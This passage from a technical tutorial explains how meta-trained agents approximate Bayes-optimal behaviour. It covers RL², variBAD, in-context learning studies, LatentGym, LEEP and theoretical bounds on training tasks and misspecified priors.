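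After any history, an agent whose prior is the training distribution holds some belief $b$. When that history occurs in training, taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ and reward $r$ with frequency $P_b(s',r\mid s,a)$, the forecast in the Bellman equation. Like the belief, this frequency doesn't depend on the policy that produced the history.

The average return over the sampled tasks is therefore an estimate of $J_p(\pi)$ for policies with memory, and the policy that maximises $J_p$ among those is by definition the Bayes-optimal one. This is useful because an ordinary training procedure, with no explicit task probabilities, leads towards a policy that would otherwise be intractable to calculate. However, the training needs a very large amount of data.

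We can also predict from this argument what the memory should contain. Suppose the task is to forecast flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $n$ flips with $n_H$ heads, the best forecast of heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, so only the counts matter, and heads-tails can lead to the same memory as tails-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states, which formed nearly the same lattice as the pairs of counts.

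This can happen even when nobody intends it. A network with a finite number of memory states that trains on one endless stream of data must return to some state over and over. The stretches between returns then act as separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues warn that what the network learns is then hard to control, because nobody chose the task distribution.

### What the argument assumes

The result requires a network that can represent the best policy, a very large number of sampled tasks, and training that reaches the optimum. Ortega and colleagues call this last condition a very strong assumption.

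How much memory the network needs depends on the tasks. Twenty coin flips have over a million possible sequences but only 21 possible totals of heads, so a network that predicts flips can treat histories with the same number of heads alike. If the order mattered at every step, the number of cases to distinguish would grow exponentially with the horizon.

Reaching the optimum is harder for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent on the panel sees only the results of its own presses. Suppose the panel has the extra button that lights up the rewarded one. Pressing the extra button is a waste until the network can use the light, so early updates make the agent less likely to press it, and the agent may stop before it learns what the light means. Ortega and colleagues start with nearly random actions and reduce the randomness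 gradually, which gives the network time to learn the consequences of actions that look bad at first. Researchers mostly find a good schedule for reducing the randomness by trial and error.

The training objective matters as much as the tasks. In another version of the loop, an expert who knows the task supplies the right action at each step, and the agent learns to predict that action. The trained agent performs Thompson sampling and never uses the lamp, because the expert it imitates never needs it.

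Even a perfectly trained agent is optimal only for the training distribution. Training doesn't constrain what the network does after histories that never occurred in training, so its behaviour then depends on how it happens to generalise. The same is true when a task lasts longer than the training tasks.

### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on 14 small problems with known solutions. In ten of them, a network predicted the next item in a sequence, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Every sequence lasted 20 steps.

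Three of the forecasting problems used coins and differed only in the distribution of biases. If all biases are equally likely, the right forecast of heads is 1/2 before the first flip and 2/3 after one head. Under another distribution, which favours tails, the right forecasts are 1/6 and 2/7. Two networks of the same design, each trained on one of these distributions, should therefore give different forecasts after the same flip.

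For the forecasting problems, the researchers measured how far the network's probabilities were from the exact ones. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. Their reference agent used Gittins indices, which are precomputed scores that determine which machine to play next. Across 500 test sequences and ten training runs per problem, they found the networks virtually indistinguishable from the exact agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour. The networks also matched the exact agents when sequences ran for 30 steps.

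The slot-machine comparison is the less precise of the two, because agents can earn equal rewards while making different choices. Also, Gittins indices are exactly optimal only for an endless run with discounted rewards, so over 20 steps the reference agent may fall slightly short of the optimum.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They gave both agents the same inputs, reduced the network's memory to as many numbers as the exact agent needs (between two and four), and trained a second network to translate those numbers into the exact agent's state. When the exact agent started from the translated state, its output closely matched the network's for both kinds of problem.

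Translating the exact agent's states into the network's was less accurate than the reverse. The exact agent's state holds only the counts of heads and tails, so it is the same after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The network may store the two sequences differently, because training doesn't favor merging them, and its state then can't be recovered from the counts alone.

Part of this internal match would appear without any training. In the slot-machine problems, the researchers could often translate the memory of an untrained network about as well as that of a trained one. They suspect that a large random network's memory ends up in a different state after each history, so a translator can recover the counts from it. The trained network's outputs are therefore better evidence than its memory that training produced a Bayesian computation.

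### An explicit belief in variBAD

In RL² the return is the only training signal, so the network has to learn what to remember and how to use it at the same time. Zintgraf and colleagues separate these two jobs in a method called variBAD. An encoder reads the history so far and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over $m$, a short list of numbers that represents the task. This bell curve is the agent's learned belief about the task, and the policy receives it along with the current state. A decoder, needed only in training, uses $m$ to predict all the states and rewards in the trial, including those after the encoder formed its belief.

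At each step $t$, the encoder and decoder train to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_t}\left[\log p(\tau\mid m)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\right),$$

where $q_t$ is the belief after $t$ steps, $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and rewards, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is high when the belief predicts well. The second is a penalty for changing the belief, so the belief moves only as far as better predictions justify. The policy trains on the return, as before. Without the decoder and its objective, variBAD becomes RL².

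Humplik and colleagues also train a policy on a learned belief, but their method needs information such as a task description during training, while VariBAD needs only the agent's own experience.

In the small grid with a hidden goal, variBAD came close to the exact Bayes-optimal agent. It searched cells it hadn't visited, where its predicted chance of finding the goal was generally slightly too high. In cells it had visited, the predicted chance fell to about zero. From the third episode on, it matched an agent that knew where the goal was, which the exact agent did one episode earlier. In a second test, with a goal somewhere on a semicircle, Zintgraf and colleagues trained variBAD and RL² on three episodes per task and then ran them for 30. Both adapted quickly, but RL² was less stable over the longer run. But variBAD has no formal guarantees, and both tests were simple enough for the researchers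 to see what good exploration looks like.

### When a network memorises its training tasks

If a designer draws 50 coins once and trains a network only on those, the training distribution is the list of 50 coins, not the wider distribution they came from. The argument of Ortega and colleagues then predicts an agent that is optimal for the list.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this solution the memorising predictor. Its generalising predictor is the Bayesian agent for the wider distribution. Suppose the list has only two coins, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that lands heads 75% of the time. After eight heads in a row, the memorising predictor is almost sure that it has the 75% coin, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.75. A generalising predictor that initially considers every bias equally likely forecasts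 0.9. Memorising works better as long as only those two coins turn up, but much worse on a new coin that nearly always lands heads.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied this choice for linear regression. They gave a network pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next output. Networks trained on few rules memorised them. Above a certain number of rules, known as the task-diversity threshold, the networks behaved like the generalising predictor and could handle new rules from the same distribution. This was surprising because memorising would still have given a lower error on the training rules.

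Later work suggests that the threshold isn't a fixed number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on regression, on classification, and on forecasting which ball comes out of an urn next. They describe a network's preference between the two solutions with the formula

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-C(D).$$

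$N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of training tasks. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training error is, and $C$ is how much more complex that predictor is, which the researchers estimate by compressing its code and data. They find the constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, and a third inside $C$, by fitting the formula to trained networks.

Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the first term grows and the network may switch to memorising. A network can therefore handle new tasks at first and later lose that ability. Training on more tasks delays the switch, and the delay grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts, so $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

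With three fitted constants for each setting, the formula explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' regression forecasts and did similarly well in the other two settings. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that more training only brought such networks closer to generalising. Wider networks memorised more. So a number of tasks that is enough to make a small network generalise after a short run may be too few for a larger network or a longer run. The formula covers only these two predictors, and a network could have more than two ways to solve harder problems.

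In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and how different they were from one another. Each task was a linear rule with ten inputs, which corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers on directions within some angle of a fixed direction and tested them on all directions. When the angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on rules from their training range. Above that, they did about equally well in every direction, including those left out of training. Adding noise to the data raised this threshold to about 135°.

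In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one. The networks therefore had to train on most of the space before they could fully handle the rest, although the farthest missing direction was 60° from the nearest training rule. An exact Bayesian agent for the training distribution would fail on the missing rules, because it gives them zero probability whatever it observes. The networks could handle these rules only because they had not learned the optimal solution for their training distribution.

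Narrow training also had an advantage. A network trained on directions within 90° or less beat least squares, the standard general-purpose method, when it had seen only a few examples of a new rule from its range. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks, varying the angle and the number of training rules (from 4 to 2,048). Some fitted only their training rules, some also handled new rules from the same range, and some handled rules in any direction.

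All of these threshold results are for prediction. The numbers can't be assumed to hold in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to gather its own evidence and may stop looking too early. There are separate theoretical bounds on how many training tasks are enough for such agents.

### Training a language model across related games

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) does use reinforcement learning. It applies the meta-training loop to a language model that plays ten text games in a row. The record of earlier games stays in the model's input and serves as its memory. All ten games share a hidden pattern, called the latent. In number guessing, for example, the model tries to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The latent might be that all ten targets come from the same three numbers. The latent corresponds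 to the hidden task, and each game is an episode of that task.

The researchers set the latent, so they can change it without changing the game, the prompt, the feedback or the number of games. A wider range of numbers makes each game harder, while a larger set of targets makes the latent harder to identify. Knowing the latent helps a lot when the target is one of two numbers between 1 and 1,000, but much less when it is one of ten between 1 and 100. The researchers can leave the latent out of the prompt, hint at it or state it outright.

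Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all have stronger successors now, repeatedly started a new binary search in later games, although the same three targets kept coming back. Mittal and colleagues then used GRPO to train two versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. One trained on isolated games. The other trained on sequences of ten games with a shared latent and was rewarded for its total over the sequence. The table gives the average reward over ten games, out of a maximum of 10. The last two columns are for a latent that neither version saw in training.

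| Game | Before training | Single games | Sequences | Single games, new latent | Sequences, new latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Word Ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.35 |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | 3.07 | 5.07 |

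On latents from training, the models trained on sequences earned 39% more on average than those trained on single games. Number guessing gives the clearest evidence that the models trained on sequences learned to adapt. The reported gains imply that both versions earned about 0.35 in the first game. By the tenth, the version trained on sequences earned 0.63 and the other 0.31. In Wordle, most of the gap comes from the decline of the version trained on single games, which got 61% worse from the first game to the last, while the version trained on sequences improved by only 11%. The single-game version had never trained with a long record of earlier games in its input, which may explain some of its decline.

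The models also remained weak players. Even in the widest range, about 10,000 numbers, binary search needs at most 14 guesses. Under the scoring rule, it would score at least 7.2 over ten games without learning anything about the latent, more than the 5.78 in the table. A model trained on sequences from four different games did better, scoring 7.92 in number guessing.

To separate finding the latent from using it, Mittal and colleagues had one model play the first few games, then gave the record of those games to another model to play the rest. In number guessing, using the sequence-trained model for the later games raised the reward in those games by 13% to 30%. Using it for the early games raised the reward in the later games by only 0.7% to 17.4%. The smaller effect makes sense in number guessing, because every solved game reveals its target however the model found it.

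On the new latents, training on sequences still gave 26% more reward on average than training on single games. The exception was Secretary, in which the agent sees 20 candidates one at a time and has to accept the best. In the training sequences, the best candidate came first, came second or was the only one with a score above 0.6. In the new sequences the scores kept rising, so the best candidate always came last. Waiting for the last candidate would have earned all 10 points, but the model got 4.31. It had trained on sequences that reward accepting an early candidate or the first high score, which fails when the best candidate comes last.

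The feedback an agent gets between games is also part of its training distribution. Models trained with the right answer shown after every game lost about half a point when they were told only whether they had succeeded. Models trained with this sparser feedback maintained their performance when the feedback changed.

In the hardest test, models trained on three of the four kinds of game and then played the fourth, which had been held out of training. They beat the original model on all four held-out kinds, by 2% to 21%. But in number guessing, the trained model's reward still fell by 9% from the first game to the last. In Hangman, the trained model already earned about 0.55 in the first game, compared with 0.36 for the original model, so much of its advantage there came from playing better from the start. Mittal and colleagues compared the trained models only with the original model, and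 a model trained on single games of the other three kinds might have improved just as much.

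## Training on a limited or wrong sample of tasks

Ideally, every training batch contains new tasks drawn from the distribution the agent will later face. Many designers have only a limited or inaccurate source of tasks, such as 200 levels of a game with no way to make more, or a simulator whose tasks differ from real ones. A limited sample gives the agent too little information about tasks it never saw, and a wrong sample gives it misleading information about them. In both cases, an agent that performs perfectly in training can do badly afterwards.

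### What training leaves unknown

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. The robot can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters' enclosure. With enough practice in a few training zoos, it learns to read their maps perfectly, and so comes to rely on maps. In new zoos it will misread some of them. If it reads fewer than 95% of the new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

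The map gives the robot all the information it needs to find the otters, so this isn't a hidden task in the ordinary sense. A memoryless policy that could read any map would find them every time. But the training maps are consistent with many ways of reading new ones, and the robot can't tell which is right, so it is still uncertain where the otters are.

To make this precise, Ghosh and colleagues start with a prior over possible environments and update it on the training data $D$. The result is a posterior $P(M\mid D)$, where each $M$ specifies how the environment behaves in every situation, including those left out of training. We can then treat each test episode as if someone drew one $M$ from this posterior without telling the agent which. The expected test return is

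$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[V_M(\pi)\right],$$

which is the familiar score $J_p(\pi)$ with the posterior in place of $p$. This is the epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior is right, the best policy for new tasks is the Bayes-optimal policy for the posterior, which may differ from the best policy for the training tasks.

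In ordinary classification the difference hardly matters, because a system that gets one guess per image should always give the label to which it assigns the highest probability. It matters when the agent can act several times in the same task, or when some mistakes are much worse than others, as in the earlier example where the policy that was right in 99% of tasks lost points on average.

### Guessing the label of a picture

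Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a task that is almost ordinary classification. An agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard dataset of clothing images with ten labels, and guesses the label. The episode ends when the guess is right. Otherwise the agent loses 1 point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained it on 10,000 images and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, they started its training with a record of every possible guess for every training image.

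The trained agent either named a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. It repeated the label because its policy depended only on the picture, which didn't change after a wrong guess. Training gave it no incentive to try another label after a mistake, because the best policy for the training images names each one correctly on the first try. Memory alone might not have helped, since an agent that already knows every training image gets no practice at recovering from mistakes.

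They compared this agent with two others. One made the same first guess as the trained agent and, if that was wrong, guessed at random from then on. The other used a classifier to try the labels in order of probability, never repeating one. All three did equally well on the training images, but the other two did better on new ones.

Suppose an agent looks at a new picture and correctly gives it a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat.

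| Policy | Wrong guesses if shirt | Wrong guesses if coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Guess shirt, then any of the ten labels at random | 0 | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| Best memoryless policy (shirt 75%, coat 25%) | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Guess shirt, then coat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

For the same reason as with the four buttons, the optimal strategy for an agent with memory is to guess the labels from most likely to least likely, without repeating any that were wrong.

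The best memoryless policy follows the square-root rule from the earlier guessing game. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that label $y$ is right and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the agent guesses it. If $y$ is right, the agent makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average, ignoring the time limit, so the overall average is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1.$$

Guessing $y$ slightly more often reduces this sum at a rate of $p(y)/\pi(y)^2$. At the optimum, that rate must be the same for every label, because otherwise the agent could reduce the sum further by moving some probability from one label to another. So $\pi(y)$ must be proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of shirt, the agent should guess shirt three times as often as coat.

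A common training method gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this can produce exactly the right amount of randomness in some guessing games. In general it doesn't, because the bonus, like the uniform noise in the branching tree, does not depend on what the agent knows.

### An ensemble that disagrees about new levels

For a video game, nobody can compute the posterior over all the levels an agent hasn't seen. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which trains four policies at once:

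1. From the available training levels, draw four sets at random with replacement. Each set contains some levels several times and leaves others out.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Combine the four policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. During training, penalise each policy for departing from the combined one.

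On familiar screens the four policies mostly agree, so the combined policy strongly favors one action. On unfamiliar screens they may disagree, and the combined policy then splits its choices among the actions they favor. If three policies always go left and the fourth always goes right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go right only a quarter of the time. Ghosh and colleagues prefer this rule to averaging because the best policy under uncertainty may need actions that look poor in most of the sampled environments. The penalty is needed because four policies that each do well on their own levels can still combine into one that does badly everywhere.

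LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance, with the standard 200 training levels. Averaged over five runs, LEEP had a clearly higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish their returns were about the same, but LEEP's varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return, unlike LEEP's, fell during training until the agent did worse than the random policy it started from.

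Some of LEEP's advantage comes from using several policies. In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than the full method. Replacing the combination rule with a plain average also lowered the test return. Distral, a related method for training on many tasks, learned the training levels faster but didn't generalise as well.

These results date from 2021 and use the easy setting of Procgen, and the researchers call four samples a crude approximation to the posterior. The results are better evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps than of how well current agents can play these games. The experiments also do not show how many training levels would have been enough, a question that later theoretical work addresses for agents with memory.

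### How many training tasks are enough

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) first estimate the task distribution from $n$ sampled tasks. A list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers describes each task. If the agent has to find a goal on a half-circle, for example, $d$ is 1 because one angle specifies the goal's position. They place a small bell curve on each sampled $\theta$ and average the curves. This technique, kernel density estimation, gives an estimate $\hat f$ of the true density $f$ that also covers tasks between the sampled ones. The agent then uses the Bayes-optimal policy for $\hat f$.

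The first step is to bound how much an error in the estimated task distribution can worsen the chosen policy. Rimon and colleagues use costs instead of rewards. If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$ and the agent acts for $T$ steps in total, replacing the true distribution $f$ with the estimate $\hat f$ changes any policy's expected cost by at most $C_{\max}T\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$, where the last factor is the total absolute difference between the two densities. The chosen policy is at least as good as any other under $\hat f$. Under $f$, its expected cost can therefore exceed the optimal policy's by at most twice this bound, because the change of distribution affects the expected costs of both policies.

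The second step is to bound the error of the estimate. Together they give the result that, with probability at least $1-1/n$, the policy's expected cost exceeds that of the true Bayes-optimal policy by at most

$$2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}.$$

$|\Theta|$ is the volume of the parameter space, which must be finite, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on the dimension and the density but not on $n$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the density is. The difference $|f(\theta)-f(\theta')|$ must be at most a constant times $\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^\alpha$, so similar tasks must have similar densities. The density must also be bounded. The proof further assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from the true distribution and that the designer knows each task's $\theta$, uses the best width for the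 bell curves, and can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate exactly.

The dimension $d$ has a severe effect on the bound because it appears in the exponent. In the smoothest case, $\alpha=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, the number of tasks needed to halve the bound's last factor grows with $d$ as follows.

| Dimension of the task parameters | Exponent | Increase in tasks needed to halve the factor |
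|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 times |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 times |
| 10 | 1/12 | 4,096 times |
| 480 | 1/482 | about $10^{145}$ times |

The last row shows a small environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs, where the designer knows nothing in advance about the transitions or costs. Every probability is then a separate parameter, for a total of $10^2\times4 + 10\times4\times2 = 480$.

Most task families have more structure than this. If the tasks in a grid world differ only in the location of the goal, two coordinates are enough to identify each task. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for tasks that lie close to a flat surface of lower dimension $d'$, which they estimate from the sampled tasks by principal component analysis. The exponent then depends on $d'$ instead of $d$, but the bound gains an error term that grows with $T^2$ and depends on how well the method finds the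 surface and how far the tasks lie from it. This bound also requires that small changes in $\theta$ make only small changes to the rewards and transitions.

If the possible tasks form a finite list, the designer can count how often each task appears instead of using bell curves. The bound on the loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled tasks, and grows with the square root of the length of the list. For the panel with four buttons and ten presses, the loss after 10,000 sampled panels is at most just under 1 point, with 99% probability. After 100 panels, the bound is about 7 points out of 10, even at 90% probability.

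The actual loss would be much smaller than the bound. If button 1 is the right one 70% of the time, it will almost certainly be the most common right button in a sample of 100 panels. The agent only needs the estimate to find which button to try first, because the order of the other three makes no difference. The bound is larger because it also covers families in which a small error in the estimate changes the return by much more.

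An alternative is to train a policy with memory on the sampled tasks without estimating their distribution. Rimon and colleagues compare their result with Tamar and others' earlier bound for this approach. The main term of that bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ whatever the dimension, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps because the number of possible histories grows exponentially too. The bound also requires that any outcome possible in one task be possible in all of them. Estimating the distribution therefore has the better guarantee when tasks are long and can be described by a few numbers.

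For their experiments, Rimon and colleagues modified variBAD, the method with an explicit belief, whose learned code for each task can serve as $\theta$. They fitted bell curves to these codes, sampled new codes from the fitted distribution, and used variBAD's decoder to simulate the corresponding tasks. The agent trained on these "dream environments" as well as the real ones. They tested it on 50 new goals in the search for a goal on a half-circle.

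With 20 or 30 training tasks, the dreams raised the average return modestly. With 40, ordinary variBAD was already close to optimal, perhaps partly because the task family has only one dimension. With 10, both versions failed on new goals. A rival method that created new tasks by averaging the codes of several real ones did worse than the bell curves. Rimon and colleagues suggest this may be because an average of several points on the edge of the half-circle would lie inside it, where there are no goals.

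### A slightly wrong prior

An agent that plans with the wrong task distribution may make worse choices at every step. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on how much this can cost. They consider bandit problems in which the agent uses Thompson sampling with a new draw before each action. Let $p$ be the true prior, $q$ the prior the agent uses, and $R_p(\mathrm{TS}_q)$ its expected total reward. Then

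$$\left|R_p(\mathrm{TS}_p)-R_p(\mathrm{TS}_q)\right|\le 2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\cdot B.$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of actions the agent takes in one task. $B$ is the largest gap, within any one task, between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to the same event. If one prior gives the four buttons chances of 25% each and the other gives them 26%, 24%, 25% and 25%, the distance is 0.01.

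The horizon enters squared for the following reasons:

1. At each step, the agent acts on a single task drawn from its belief. Two agents with the same history therefore differ in their action probabilities by no more than their beliefs differ.
2. Averaged over the histories that an agent with the right prior would produce, the two beliefs differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ at any step. After some histories they may be much further apart, but those histories are rare.
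3. Added up over $H$ steps, the probability that the two agents' runs come apart is at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$.
4. If they do come apart, the loss is at most $B$ per step, or $BH$ in total.

One factor of $H$ therefore comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that a single error can affect. With $H=10$, $B=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 2 points out of 10. It reaches 10 at a distance of 0.05 and is uninformative above that, since no agent can lose more than it could have earned.

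In the button example, the loss is again smaller than the bound allows. Suppose button 1 is the right one 70% of the time but the agent assumes equal odds, so the distance between the true and assumed distributions is 0.45. Thompson sampling earns 9.175 points in ten presses with the right prior and 8.5 with the wrong one. The loss is 0.675 points, while the bound is 90. Some wrong priors even improve the score. An agent that puts the chance of button 1 at 99% nearly always tries it first and earns about 9.39 points. Thompson sampling isn't optimal even with the right prior, because it too often tries other buttons first, and overconfidence in button 1 partly corrects this tendency.

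Still, no general bound can be much tighter. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about $\tfrac12H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, a quarter of the upper bound for $B=1$. Their construction needs a long horizon, far more actions than steps, and a very small distance between the priors. A loss this large arises if, for example, the wrong prior adds a small chance at every step of missing an action that would have shown the agent what to do from then on.

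The bound also covers methods that base each action on several draws from the belief, but it grows in proportion to the number of draws. It doesn't cover every method that uses a prior. For example, an agent could always choose a certain action if its prior gives any weight to tasks where that action is best. Changing the prior by a billionth could then change everything the agent does.

An agent that uses the Bayes-optimal policy for the wrong prior has a better guarantee. The first step of Rimon and colleagues' proof applies to it, and because $\lVert p-q\rVert_1$ is twice the total variation distance, the loss is at most $4\,C_{\max}T\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. With a maximum reward of 1, ten steps and a distance of 0.01, this bound is 0.4 points instead of 2, and it grows only linearly with the horizon. The argument works because the policy is optimal for some prior close to the true one,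 which Thompson sampling generally isn't. But such a policy can be computed exactly for few problems.

Sometimes only the agent's final choice counts, as when a company tests several website designs and then launches one. *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization* (Azizi, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss in the quality of that choice by $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\cdot B$, if the agent picks its final action with probability proportional to how often it tried that action. This bound is linear in the horizon, but the most the agent can lose is now $B$ instead of $BH$. With ten trials and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 20% of the maximum, the same share as before.

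### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

A designer can use these bounds to judge roughly how accurate an estimated prior has to be. Simchowitz and colleagues show how an agent can estimate a prior by exploring a series of earlier tasks. When the actions' success rates are independent and come from a standard family of distributions, the number of tasks needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted total variation distance, and roughly with the square of the number of actions. To keep the bound on the loss fixed when the horizon doubles, $\varepsilon$ has to be a quarter as large, so the agent needs 16 times as many tasks.

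Correlations between the rewards of different actions take longer to learn. If the rewards follow bell curves with any pattern of correlation, the number of tasks in the guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of actions. But ignoring the correlations can hurt performance. In one simulation the agent had ten steps per task and six actions, in two groups of three whose rewards tended to rise and fall together. An agent that estimated only the average reward of each action soon did better than one with a generic prior, but then levelled off. An agent that also estimated the correlations, using 5,000 tasks for exploration, did almost as well as one that knew the true prior. It had learned to judge all three actions in a group by trying one, much as an agent in the four rooms benefits from knowing that the same button gives the reward in every room.

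### When any positive weight is enough

The exact prior may hardly matter over a very long horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues describe the usual view that an agent will approach the best possible behaviour if its prior gives any positive weight to the true task (a "grain of truth").

For example, suppose one of two buttons gives a point 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Button 2 is the better one, but the agent's prior gives this a chance of only one in a million, so it starts by pressing button 1. Each failure divides the odds that button 1 is better by four, and each success multiplies them by four. A million is about $4^{10}$, so the agent switches to button 2 after about ten more failures than successes, which takes about 17 presses on average. In a run of 1,000 presses, it loses around 10 points this way. In a run of ten presses, it almost never gets as far as switching,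 and it earns about 2 points instead of 8.

In many applications, the agent has only a short time to learn. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can show a new visitor only a few articles before the visitor leaves. A grain of truth in the prior helps little there, because the agent never collects enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

A long horizon doesn't always help. If the agent's prior gives the true task a weight of exactly zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. The agent may also avoid the actions that would correct its belief, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent does because it believes they would lead to permanent punishment. Or it may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough, after which even an accurate belief is of no use.

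Even without such traps, learning can be slow. Mutti and Tamar consider an agent that is given a full description of every possible task in a finite set and must do well on whichever one it faces. In the worst case, its total regret over $H$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$, the same rate as for an agent given no information in advance. The average regret per episode shrinks as $H$ grows, but having the descriptions reduces it only slightly.

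Regret grows much more slowly under two conditions. First, for any two tasks in the set, some action in some state must lead to noticeably different results. Second, the agent must be able to reach every state within half an episode on average. It can then test the candidate tasks against each other until only one remains, and follow the best policy for that task. With an adapted version of an algorithm by Chen and others, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Going from 1,000 episodes to a million roughly doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

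More possible tasks still make identification harder. Mutti and Tamar prove that under these conditions alone, regret must grow in proportion to the number of tasks for some sets of tasks. Faster identification requires more structure. For instance, a film recommender could first find out which genre a user likes and then look for the user's tastes within it, instead of comparing every pair of possible users.

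### Preparing for several sizes of shift

A designer who suspects that the test tasks will differ from the training tasks, but doesn't know by how much, can train several agents and choose between them later. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called DiAMetR in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example is a robot that learns to search for goals in one area. If a goal lies slightly outside that area, the robot may keep searching where goals used to be.

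They analyse a simplified version in which the agent checks one place per episode, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, until it finds the goal. If it checks the right place with probability $d$, it needs $1/d$ episodes on average. This is the same as the guessing game, so the best probabilities follow the square-root rule. Suppose there are 100 places, and the goal is usually in a familiar area of 10 places. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find the goal.

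| Share of goals outside the area that the agent prepared for | 1% of test goals outside | 50% of test goals outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never finds some goals | never finds some goals |
| 1% | 17 | 201 |
| 50% | 41 | 80 |

An agent that expects no goals outside the area never looks there, so its expected search time is infinite if even one goal in a hundred lies outside. Preparing for a large shift prevents this but makes the agent slow when the shift is small. Ajay and colleagues prove that, when very few training goals lie outside the area, the extra regret grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the shift the agent prepared for and the shift it meets. A mismatch by a factor of 100 in either direction therefore adds regret of about ten times the basic scale of the problem. With a series of agents prepared for increasing shifts, the mismatch is no larger than the gap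 between neighbouring agents.

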